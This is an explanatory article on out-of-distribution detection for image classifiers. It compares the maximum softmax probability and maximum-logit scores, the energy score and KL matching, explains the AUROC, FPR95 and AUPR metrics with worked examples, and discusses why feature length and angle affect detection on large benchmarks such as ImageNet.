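# Out-of-distribution detection on large image datasets: the benchmarks and the maximum-logit baseline

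## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of detecting inputs of a kind that a machine-learning model's training did not cover. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which learn a fixed set of K classes from labelled images and assign one of those classes to any image they receive. A classifier trained on dogs, cats and trucks will therefore label a photograph of a violin as a dog, a cat or a truck. Researchers call images of the trained classes in-distribution (ID) and all other images out-of-distribution (OOD).

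A detector outputs a score s(x) for how familiar the image x looks, alongside the predicted class. The operator picks a threshold τ. The system uses the predicted class if s(x) is at least τ and rejects the image otherwise. What happens after a rejection depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention asking a person, steering towards a safe state and declining to predict.

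A classifier can also be trained on some OOD images alongside its usual ones. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) argued that this retraining is computationally demanding and eventually intractable because the supply of possible OOD images is endless. It added that a network might have to be extremely large to both classify images and detect OOD ones well. Training on a sample of outliers has since worked on small images, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, knew of no such method that had succeeded on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

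Safety researchers are interested in out-of-distribution detection because of how classifiers fail. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed out that a classifier facing unfamiliar data often fails silently, giving a wrong class with high confidence. Their example was a medical diagnosis model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses for difficult cases that a doctor should have looked at. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, described detection as a component of machine-learning safety, with self-driving cars and novel microorganisms as examples. A detector gives the rest of the system a chance to do something sensible before acting on a wrong answer, though it doesn't correct the classifier's answer about the violin.

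### From logits to a score

A neural classifier passes an image through a long series of layers. Just before the end it has reduced the image to a vector h, often of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the penultimate features. One last linear layer, with weights W and offsets b, turns that vector into K numbers, one per class:

$$z = W^\top h + b$$

These are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. To get something that looks like a probability, the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

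$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and truck are 3, 2 and 1. Softmax gives the dog about 67%. If only the dog's logit rises, from 3 to 5, its share rises to about 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed much of the problem with softmax confidence to this fast-growing exponential, since modest changes in the logits produce very uneven outputs, and the outputs are rarely spread evenly over the classes even when the image belongs to none of them.

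Their proposed detector nevertheless uses exactly this output. It takes the largest of the softmax probabilities as the score:

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

MSP stands for maximum softmax probability. A high value marks the image as ID, and a low value marks it as OOD. MSP can work even when the confidence values are badly wrong as probabilities, because a detector only needs them to differ between the two groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. That is far too high as an estimate of the chance of being right, but confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so a threshold could separate most of the noise from most of the digits.

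MSP is a post-hoc detector, which means it is computed from an already trained classifier without retraining. In *OpenOOD*, a software package and set of benchmarks for comparing detectors, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) regard such methods as better suited to practice because they work with an existing model and avoid computationally demanding training. Some post-hoc detectors use only the logits, such as MSP and MaxLogit, which takes the largest logit as the score. Others compare the penultimate features h with those of the training images. All of them depend on the classifier, so a detector's result always reflects both the detector and the classifier.

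In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate a detector. The evaluation treats one existing dataset as in-distribution (ID) and others as out-of-distribution (OOD), then measures how well the detector's score separates them. Nearly every later benchmark uses this method.

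### What counts as out-of-distribution

Most benchmarks treat images as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if they come from new classes, although the name suggests that any change in the distribution of the data should count. Zhang and colleagues said that earlier papers lacked a formal definition, and they supplied one. Roughly, a source of images is OOD if almost all of its probability falls in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Pictures of cars are therefore OOD for an animal classifier. Read literally, the definition would also seem to include heavily blurred dogs if the training pictures were all sharp. But Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as in-distribution because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog, so in practice the class label determines whether an image is OOD.

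Bitterwolf and colleagues give the strictest version of the working rule, which counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object of any training class, even in the background. Whether commonly used test sets follow this rule is a separate and major question.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines two kinds of change, semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift, as with the violin, the test data and training data have no labels in common. A photograph of an apple is a semantic shift for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Under covariate shift, as with the blurry dog, the images look different but their correct labels stay the same. The distribution of images, P(x), changes, while the distribution of labels given an image, P(y | x), does not. Real test sets usually mix the two,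 because photographs of new classes tend to come from a different website or collection procedure, and a detector can then do well by detecting the difference in style.

Benchmarks also grade OOD images by difficulty. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a small photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it also shows a single everyday object at the same size. Far-OOD images, such as a picture of a house number, plainly differ. The criterion for this split varies. In the original OpenOOD, near-OOD test sets had only semantic shift, and far-OOD sets also had an obvious change of style. In its successor, Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 test sets by image content alone. For ImageNet, they found no clear way to say which unfamiliar images were "near" all 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them.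 The near-OOD sets on that benchmark are therefore harder by construction. When test sets are sorted by content, near-OOD is not always harder. With a classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, MSP separated near-OOD images from ID images slightly better than it separated far-OOD ones.

A detector can also be designed for either of two tasks. In new-class detection, it should flag all images whose class was absent from training, and only those. In failure detection, it should flag every image that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier for dogs, cats and trucks is shown a violin, a dog that it labels correctly, and a dog that it labels as a cat. Both tasks require the detector to flag the violin, because its class was absent from training and any label the classifier gives it is wrong. Both also require the detector to pass the correctly labelled dog. Flagging the dog labelled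 as a cat counts as a false alarm in new-class detection but as a success in failure detection.

The same detector can look good or poor depending on the task, because a low score on a confusing dog photograph is an error in new-class detection but correct in failure detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested separately whether MSP could find misclassified images within the ordinary test set and whether it could find images from elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky observe that most later OOD papers measured new-class detection, though they often gave preventing failures as their motive.

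### Scoring the detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one image in a hundred is OOD, a detector that labels every image ID is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how the operator weighs a missed anomaly against a false alarm. The standard measures avoid these problems in different ways. To illustrate, suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four OOD images the scores 7, 5, 4 and 1, where higher means more familiar.

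AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The ID images with scores 9 and 8 each score higher than all four OOD images, the one with 6 scores higher than three, and the one with 3 scores higher only than the OOD image with 1. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12 wins, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 75%. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. On the test with random noise and handwritten digits, MSP reached an AUROC of 90% despite the average confidence of 91% on noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave a rough scale in a footnote, which they called debatable: above 90% is excellent, 80 to 90% good, 70 to 80% fair, and below 60% a fail.

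The AUROC is the same whichever group is called "positive". Some papers score familiarity and others score strangeness, but negating every score and swapping the two groups leaves the same pairs ranked correctly.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of negatives that a detector misclassifies when its threshold is set so that it classifies 95% of the positives correctly. A lower score is better. Papers disagree about which images are the positives, and that choice changes the FPR95.

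The same detector, with the same scores, can have a different FPR95 depending on which group counts as positive. If ID images are the positives, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that it also accepts. If OOD images are the positives, the threshold is set so that the detector catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that it also flags. The toy set has only four images in each group, so this example uses 100% instead of 95%. To accept every ID image, the threshold must drop to 3, and the detector then also accepts three of the four OOD images (7, 5 and 4), for a false positive rate of 75%. To catch every OOD image, the threshold must rise above 7, and the detector then also flags two of the four ID images (6 and 3), for a false positive rate of 50%.

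To compute FPR95, Bitterwolf and colleagues accept 95% of ID images and measure the share of OOD images that are also accepted. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, who introduced MaxLogit, treat anomalies as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as anomalies. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) explicitly states the same rule. The first version of OpenOOD treated ID images as the positives, and version 1.5 switched to OOD images.

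| Source | Held at 95% | What FPR95 then counts | Toy set, at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection* | OOD images caught | ID images flagged | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *OpenOOD v1.5* | OOD images caught | ID images flagged | 50% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues, *In or Out?* | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted | 75% |
| Yang and colleagues, *OpenOOD* | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted | 75% |

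Both versions are reasonable. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID images resembles deployment, because an operator can do it without knowing what the anomalies will look like. Setting it to catch 95% of anomalies resembles meeting a safety requirement and tolerating the false alarms that result, but finding that threshold requires a sample of those anomalies.

FPR95 figures from the two groups of papers are not comparable. For MaxLogit on a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues report 35.8%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report 74.3%. The figures count different mistakes. They also come from differently trained networks and different test images (the lower figure's include random noise and computer-generated blobs). Readers cannot tell from the two numbers alone how much each difference contributes to the gap.

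AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the remaining common measure. With OOD images as the positives, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. AUPR averages the precision over all levels of recall. In the toy set, AUPR is about 77% with OOD images as the positives and about 83% with ID images as the positives, so a reader again has to know which group counts as positive.

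AUPR also depends on how rare the positives are. If each of the four ID images is replaced with ten copies, there are 40 ID images and still four OOD images. The AUROC stays at 75% and both versions of the false positive rate are unchanged, but the AUPR for OOD images falls from 77% to 39%, because any threshold that flags ID images now flags ten times as many of them. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of about the share of positives in the test set, which here drops from 50% to 9%. This sensitivity is the reason to use AUPR when anomalies are rare, but it also makes an AUPR hard to interpret without knowing the mix of ID and OOD images, which experimenters choose when they build a benchmark. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control* used one OOD image for every five ID images. OpenOOD v1.5 sets 45,000 ImageNet test images against one OOD set of 49,000 images and another of 5,879.

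### The small-image tests

For several years, researchers ran these measurements mostly on very small images. The usual ID dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that hardly overlap. The OOD images came from whatever other datasets were available. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on CIFAR-10 with photographs of scenes and random noise as the OOD images, and it reached AUROCs of 95% and 97%. Other researchers used house numbers, handwritten digits and close-ups of textures.

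Some of these tests left little room for improvement. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) tested a classifier trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, against several kinds of noise, textures and scenes. Plain MSP averaged an AUROC of 97.95%, and fine-tuning the classifier with a separate collection of outliers raised the average to 99.96%. Yang and colleagues, reviewing the field for OpenOOD, noted that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99% and saw no value in raising a score from 99.2% to 99.4%.

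High scores of this sort are weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects when the OOD images are so unlike the ID images in other ways. Zhang and colleagues left two popular test sets out of OpenOOD v1.5 because they contained visible processing artefacts that made the OOD images easy to identify. They also criticised tuning a detector's settings on the same test images used for its published score. With cleaner and harder OOD images, there is still room for improvement on the small datasets. In their experiments, MSP reached an AUROC of about 88% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and about 80% for CIFAR-100.

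The more serious worry was that a ranking of detectors on ten classes might not hold for a thousand. Zhang and colleagues found that it often does not. For instance, a detector based on distances to the nearest training images was among the best post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10 but fell well below plain MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had mainly criticized existing work for its low-resolution images and short class lists. MSP was still among the strongest detectors in that small setting, and they suspected this was because the classes were few and clearly distinct.

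## Why does softmax confidence fail with many classes, and what does the maximum logit do instead?

CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, while ImageNet-1K has separate classes for many breeds. A photograph of a dog from behind may fit several of those breeds about equally well. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier divides the probability among those breeds and none of them gets much. MSP is then low, and a detector based on it will tend to reject the photograph even though the training set contained many dogs.

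This is the diagnosis that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for MSP's poor results with long class lists. Low confidence can mean that an image is unfamiliar. It can also mean that the image is familiar but its exact class is hard to determine, and MSP gives the same low number in both cases. Their remedy was to skip the softmax step and use the largest logit directly:

$$s_{\mathrm{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

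"Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings" uses the negative of the maximum logit as an anomaly score. The paper doesn't claim that the formula is mathematically new. It argues that small benchmarks had hidden the score's value, since on CIFAR-10 it performs almost the same as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### Look-alike classes and long class lists

A made-up case with K = 1,000 classes shows how far the two scores can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives an ID photograph of a dog a logit of 12 for each of five similar breeds and 0 for the other 995 classes. It gives an OOD image a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the other 999.

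| Image | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (ID) | 12 for five breeds, 0 elsewhere | 0.20 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar object (OOD) | 8 for one class, 0 elsewhere | 0.75 | 8 |

For the dog, the five large exponentials make up nearly all of the softmax total, so each breed gets about 20%. For the OOD image, e⁸ is about 2,981 and the other 999 classes contribute 1 each, so the top class gets 2,981/3,980, or about 75%. MSP therefore ranks the OOD image as much more familiar than the dog, while MaxLogit correctly ranks the dog as more familiar.

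The example assumes that the ID image is the one with look-alikes. An unfamiliar animal could also resemble five breeds at once, and a spread-out softmax would then be a correct warning. So the argument holds only if, in practice, ties between look-alike classes are common enough among ID images to do more harm than these warnings do good. This is plausible for a thousand classes with many near-duplicates, but much less so for ten distinct ones. The argument also applies only to new-class detection, because in failure detection a low score for a dog whose breed is hard to identify can be correct.

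A long class list also lowers confidence even when no classes look alike. If one logit is 10 and all the others are 0, MSP is 0.9996 with 10 classes, 0.957 with 1,000 and 0.51 with 21,000. Each extra class adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so with 21,000 classes the others together add almost as much as the top class, which adds e¹⁰, or about 22,026.

Unlike look-alike classes, a large number of classes does not by itself harm a detector. For images with one raised logit and zeros elsewhere, a higher logit always gives a higher MSP, whatever the number of classes. Adding classes lowers the confidence values but keeps their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The order changes when images differ in their remaining logits, as the dog and the unfamiliar object do.

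The number of classes can affect logits through training. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because nothing normalises logits, but that is true only of a fixed set of logits. Training lowers the loss by raising confidence in the correct class, and with more classes, the same confidence requires a larger top logit. If all the other logits are zero, a confidence of 0.9996 requires a top logit of 10 with 10 classes and about 17.8 with 21,000. We therefore shouldn't expect a MaxLogit threshold chosen for one classifier to work for another with a different class list.

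### How MaxLogit relates to the energy score

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed another score that avoids the division by the softmax total. The energy score is that total itself, on a logarithmic scale:

$$s_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Physicists put a minus sign in front by convention, so familiar images have low energy. Without the minus sign, a higher score means a more familiar image, as with the other scores.

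Taking the logarithm of MSP turns its division by the softmax total into a subtraction, an identity that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also sets out:

$$\log s_{\mathrm{MSP}} = s_{\mathrm{MaxLogit}} - s_{\mathrm{energy}}$$

The energy paper bases its case against MSP on this equation. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the information they share. In the paper's example, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. By the equation, their largest logits must be almost the same as their energy scores, so MaxLogit would separate this pair equally well.

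The closeness is no accident. The softmax total contains the exponential of the largest logit, so it is at least that big. It has K terms, none larger than that one, so it is at most K times as big. Taking logarithms gives

$$s_{\mathrm{MaxLogit}} \le s_{\mathrm{energy}} \le s_{\mathrm{MaxLogit}} + \log K$$

The gap between the scores is therefore at most 2.3 for 10 classes, 6.9 for 1,000 and just under 10 for 21,000. It equals the negative logarithm of MSP, so it is largest when all logits are equal and close to zero when one logit dominates. If every image in a test has an MSP of at least 0.9, the gap never exceeds 0.105, and both scores must rank two images the same way if the images' largest logits differ by more than that. With 1,000 classes and no minimum MSP, the largest logits must differ by more than 6.9 to guarantee the same ranking. The scores also rank all images the same way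 if the gap is large but identical for every image, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

Look-alike classes affect MSP, the energy score and MaxLogit differently. Suppose one breed has a logit of 12 and the other 999 classes have 0. MSP is 0.994 and the energy score is 12.01. Raising four more breeds to 12 lowers MSP to 0.20, raises the energy score to 13.61 and leaves MaxLogit at 12. Having several breeds with equally high logits therefore makes the image seem less familiar under MSP, more familiar under the energy score, and equally familiar under MaxLogit.

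The choice between MaxLogit and energy seems to matter little on ImageNet-1K. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 87.0% for MaxLogit, 86.2% for energy and 82.0% for MSP. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Xiang, 2023) reports 86.6%, 87.1% and 81.8% on the same four OOD datasets with a different training run. MaxLogit and energy switched places between the two papers, while MSP was about five points behind the better of them both times.

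### Why the level of the logits means anything

There is something odd about using the largest logit at all. The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class y:

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Adding the same constant c to every logit lowers the first term by c and raises the second by c, so the loss stays the same. The predicted class and every softmax probability also stay the same. For example, logits of 3, 2 and 1 give the same training loss as logits of 103, 102 and 101.

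Adding the same constant to the logits of every image would not affect detection either, because all the MaxLogit scores would shift by the same amount. But the loss also stays the same if the constant differs from image to image. Two networks could therefore have identical softmax probabilities on every image, and so the same loss, even though MaxLogit is an excellent detector on one and useless on the other. The energy score has the same weakness, but MSP does not, because the constant cancels in the softmax.

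Part of the answer lies in how gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the last layer. For one training image with feature vector h, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight vector of class k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h$$

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the y_k add up to 1 over the classes, so the K gradients add up to zero. A training step therefore raises some weight vectors and lowers others but leaves their sum where it was. The same holds for the offsets b. Networks usually start with small random weights whose average is close to zero, and weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls the average closer still.

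If the weight vectors average to about zero, so do the logits of any image. The largest logit is then roughly the gap between the top class's logit and the average logit, and the loss does depend on that gap. MaxLogit works as a score of familiarity because of how people initialise and train networks, and one can deliberately break it by adding the same fixed vector u to every weight vector. This changes no predictions or probabilities, but it adds the dot product of u and h to MaxLogit, and that product varies between images and may be unrelated to familiarity.

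A safer version of the score would directly measure how far the top logit is above the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes LogitGap, the average difference between the top logit and each of the others. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. If a network's logits average to zero for every image, LogitGap over all K classes equals MaxLogit multiplied by K/(K − 1), so the two scores rank images identically. The paper then restricts the average to the highest few logits, because the logits of the least likely classes looked much the same for ID and OOD images and added noise.

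Most of their experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images to text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written name for each class. In these experiments, softmax confidence generally separates ID from OOD images better than MaxLogit does. This result fits the argument about the last layer but doesn't prove it. CLIP's class vectors come from text, so nothing makes them average to zero, and the level of the logits can vary between images for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

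Liang and colleagues' plots also showed that OOD images had lower top logits than ID images and higher logits for the other classes. If that holds generally, MaxLogit discards a useful sign of an unfamiliar image, which is that its logits are flatter. But the plots came from lists of 20 and 100 classes, where fewer ID images are likely to have close rivals for the top class, so they limit the scope of Hendrycks and colleagues' look-alike argument more than they contradict it.

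### Length and angle

Gradient descent explains why the level is not arbitrary. It doesn't explain why unfamiliar images should have a lower top logit. To get at that, it helps to split the logit into parts. A logit is a product of two vectors plus an offset, and any such product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k$$

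Here ‖h‖ is the length of the image's feature vector, ‖w_k‖ is the length of the weight vector for class k, θ_k is the angle between them, and b_k is the offset. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The feature length is the same for every class, so it scales all the logits together. The weight lengths and offsets are the same for every image. Only the feature length and the angles depend on the image, so any evidence that an image is unfamiliar must come from them.

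The length of h affects MSP as well as MaxLogit, so the common explanation that MaxLogit does better because softmax cancels the feature length is only partly right. Softmax cancels a constant added to all the logits, but lengthening h multiplies them. Doubling the logits 3, 2 and 1 to 6, 4 and 2, for example, raises the top probability from 67% to 87%. Ties between the top classes limit this effect. If five breeds share exactly the same top logit, none of them can get more than a fifth of the probability however long h becomes, while MaxLogit keeps growing in proportion to the length. Look-alike classes therefore stop the length of h from showing up in MSP.

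Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, make the fullest case for the length of feature vectors. Open-set recognition means detecting new classes with a classifier that also has to label the known ones. The researchers trained a small network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, kept the other four as unknown, and tracked the average feature length for test images from both groups. The lengths were similar at the start of training, but the vectors for known classes grew much longer than those for unknown classes as training went on.

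Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on the loss. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 1. The loss is 0.31, and doubling the length of h doubles the lead and cuts the loss to 0.13. If the wrong class leads by 1 instead, the loss is 1.31, and doubling the length of h raises it to 2.13, while halving the length lowers it to 0.97. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lengthening h for images that the network classifies correctly and shortening it for images that it gets wrong. They suggest that images of new classes resemble the hard training images and so end up with short vectors. They also trained a version with only two features so that they could plot every image as a point, and the unknown images lay closer to the origin. Feature length alone was a surprisingly good detector in their experiment.

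With the same improved training for both scores, MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 93.6% on this CIFAR-10 task and MSP reached 90.1%. Look-alikes can hardly explain a gain of 3.5 points with only six known classes, so this is decent evidence that something besides dispersal contributes to it. On the hardest task, with 20 known classes from a reduced ImageNet, the scores were almost tied, at 83.0% for MaxLogit and 82.7% for MSP. However, that network was also trained with softened targets (label smoothing), which may affect the two scores differently.

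### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis is one explanation for why a network produces a short vector h for objects it never trained on. Many entries of h are large when a particular visual pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present and near zero otherwise. The weight vector of each class adds up the entries for patterns typical of that class. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer entries of h are large, and the logits of all the known classes stay low. On this account, MaxLogit detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

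Some evidence supports this. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated an average of about ten features above a fixed level, compared with about six for images of the other four classes. Blurring the objects in images is a more direct test, because it removes their features and leaves the background alone. In one experiment with eight known and seven new classes of everyday objects and animals, MaxLogit separated the known from the new with an AUROC of only 67%. Blurring the known objects lowered this to 54%, so MaxLogit distinguished them from new objects little better than guessing would. Zhang and Xiang plotted the features for one CIFAR-100 class and found that ID images had larger activations on the features with larger weights for that class.

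If the hypothesis is right, some failures of MaxLogit are predictable. A dog mostly hidden behind a sofa shows few dog features, so the detector may reject it. A photograph of a dog and an unfamiliar machine gets a high score because of the dog, so the detector misses the machine. An unfamiliar animal that shares most of its features with a known one also gets a high score. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this last case the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it was trained on.

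The familiarity hypothesis is similar to Vaze and colleagues' account, but it locates the signal in the features that count towards a known class, which affect both the length and the angle of h, rather than in the total length alone. An image could activate many features that belong to no single class. Its vector would be long but would not point towards any class's weight vector, and every logit could still be low. Measuring length and angle separately can therefore help decide between the two accounts.

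### Is it the length or the angle?

Zhang and Xiang split MaxLogit into two scores: MaxCosine, the largest cosine, and MaxNorm, the feature length. MaxLogit is roughly their product, because they left out the offsets and the weight lengths, which are nearly equal in a fully trained network. They tested the scores on three CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in the training loss. The first used ordinary cross-entropy. The second added centre loss, which pulls the feature vectors of each class towards their average. The third used focal loss, which puts more weight on hard training images.

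| Training loss | MSP | MaxNorm (length) | MaxCosine (angle) | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.2% | 56.9% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Cross-entropy with centre loss | 74.9% | 64.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Focal loss | 82.1% | 43.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |

All figures are AUROCs. Length alone was a poor detector on all three networks. On the focal-loss network it was worse than chance: a random OOD image had a longer feature vector than a random ID image more often than not. The angle alone matched or slightly beat MaxLogit. Zhang and Xiang conclude that the angle makes MaxLogit effective and that the length makes it less so. On the focal-loss network, MSP also beat MaxLogit, so skipping softmax does not improve detection under every kind of training.

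The length still helped detection. When Zhang and Xiang added the two scores with an adjustable weight, instead of multiplying them, the sum beat MaxLogit by 1.4 to 3.0 points on the three networks and by 0.7 points on ImageNet-1K. It also beat the angle alone on all three networks. Changing the last layer during training made the length much more informative. When they trained with logits based only on cosines, so that the network could not reduce its loss by lengthening the vectors of easy images, MaxNorm rose from 56.9% to 76.4%. Adding centre loss raised it to 89.9%, compared with 77.4% for MaxCosine. Which part of the logit is better at detecting out-of-distribution images seems to depend heavily on how the network was trained.

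Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on trained networks by rescaling all the feature and weight vectors to length 1 and dropping the offsets. This raised the AUROC of one architecture from 91.3% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.4% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100. For another architecture, it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 75.0%. Classification accuracy barely changed in any of the four cases, so the lengths had little to do with choosing the class. Whether they helped to detect OOD images depended on the network.

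Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, give a general reason to doubt vector length as a signal. Once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, longer vectors lower the loss for nearly all of them. They argue that training therefore teaches the network to produce long vectors whatever the input, so length has little relation to how hard an image is. This conflicts with Vaze and colleagues' claim that hard images end up with shorter vectors. Tian and colleagues mainly studied whether confidence drops along with accuracy when images are corrupted, so their evidence does not settle what happens with new classes. Both effects could also be real, if a large general increase in length hides a smaller difference between easy and hard images.

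### Unfamiliar images with long feature vectors

The length explanation has a more serious problem if OOD images tend to have longer feature vectors than ID images in large-scale tests, where MaxLogit is supposed to have its advantage. There are several reports of this. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that OOD images can have long feature vectors, which raises their MaxLogit scores. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes a detector called PostMax, whose developers found that unknown images had longer vectors than known ones on large-scale data. PostMax therefore divides the largest logit by the feature length, which leaves something close to the cosine. *GHOST* also normalises the logits to reduce the influence of feature length.

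A long feature vector can give an OOD image a higher MaxLogit than an ID image. If all weight vectors have length 1 and all offsets are 0, an ID image with a feature length of 20 and a best cosine of 0.6 has a MaxLogit of 12. An OOD image with a length of 30 and a best cosine of 0.3 has a MaxLogit of 9, so the detector still ranks the pair correctly. If the OOD image's feature length is 50 instead, its MaxLogit is 15 and the ranking is wrong. Dividing MaxLogit by feature length gives 0.6 for the ID image and 0.3 for the OOD image in both cases.

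MaxLogit can therefore work even when OOD images have longer feature vectors than ID images, provided that the cosines differ by more than the lengths do. This fits the familiarity hypothesis better than it fits the pure length account, since an unfamiliar image may activate many features without activating the right combination for any class. In Zhang and Xiang's ImageNet tests, a network trained to make length informative did worst on close-ups of textures, and they suspected that the feature lengths of those images were similar to those of ID images.

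Length probably contributes on small networks with a few classes, where Vaze and colleagues measured it. But it seems unlikely to be the general reason MaxLogit works, because its effect changes in size and even direction with the network and the data. The angle, which measures how well an image's features match those of a known class, has been more dependable in ordinarily trained networks.

### KL matching as a check on the diagnosis

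None of this tests the look-alike argument itself. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to test it with another detector, KL matching, which uses all the softmax probabilities instead of only the largest. If MSP fails because some classes normally share their probability with others, a detector that accounts for each class's normal pattern should also do better than MSP.

To build the detector, they run the classifier on held-out ID images and group the images by predicted class. They need no labels for this. For each class k, they average the softmax outputs of its group to get a template d_k, the typical spread of probability when the classifier predicts that class. For a new image with softmax output p, they compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each template, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

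$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, d_k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log \frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}}$$

The divergence is zero if p and the template are identical and grows as they become more different. The anomaly score is the smallest divergence over all K templates, so an image counts as familiar if its pattern of probabilities is typical of at least one class.

The dog with five equally likely breeds shows why this helps. If the template for one of those breeds has 40% on the breed itself and 15% on each of the other four, the dog's divergence from it is about 0.09, ignoring the tiny probabilities of the remaining classes. The OOD image has 75% on one class and the rest spread evenly over the other 999. If the template for that class has 95% on the class itself and 5% spread evenly over the others, the image's divergence from it is about 0.23. KL matching therefore ranks the dog as more familiar, as MaxLogit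 does, even though the dog's top probability is far lower.

With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, the average AUROC was 88.7% for KL matching, 87.2% for MaxLogit and 85.2% for MSP. With Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, KL matching and MaxLogit tied at 85.8% and MSP had 76.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues took this similarity as support for the intuition behind MaxLogit, since two quite different ways of allowing for probability being spread across classes both beat MSP. They still recommended MaxLogit because it needs no held-out images.

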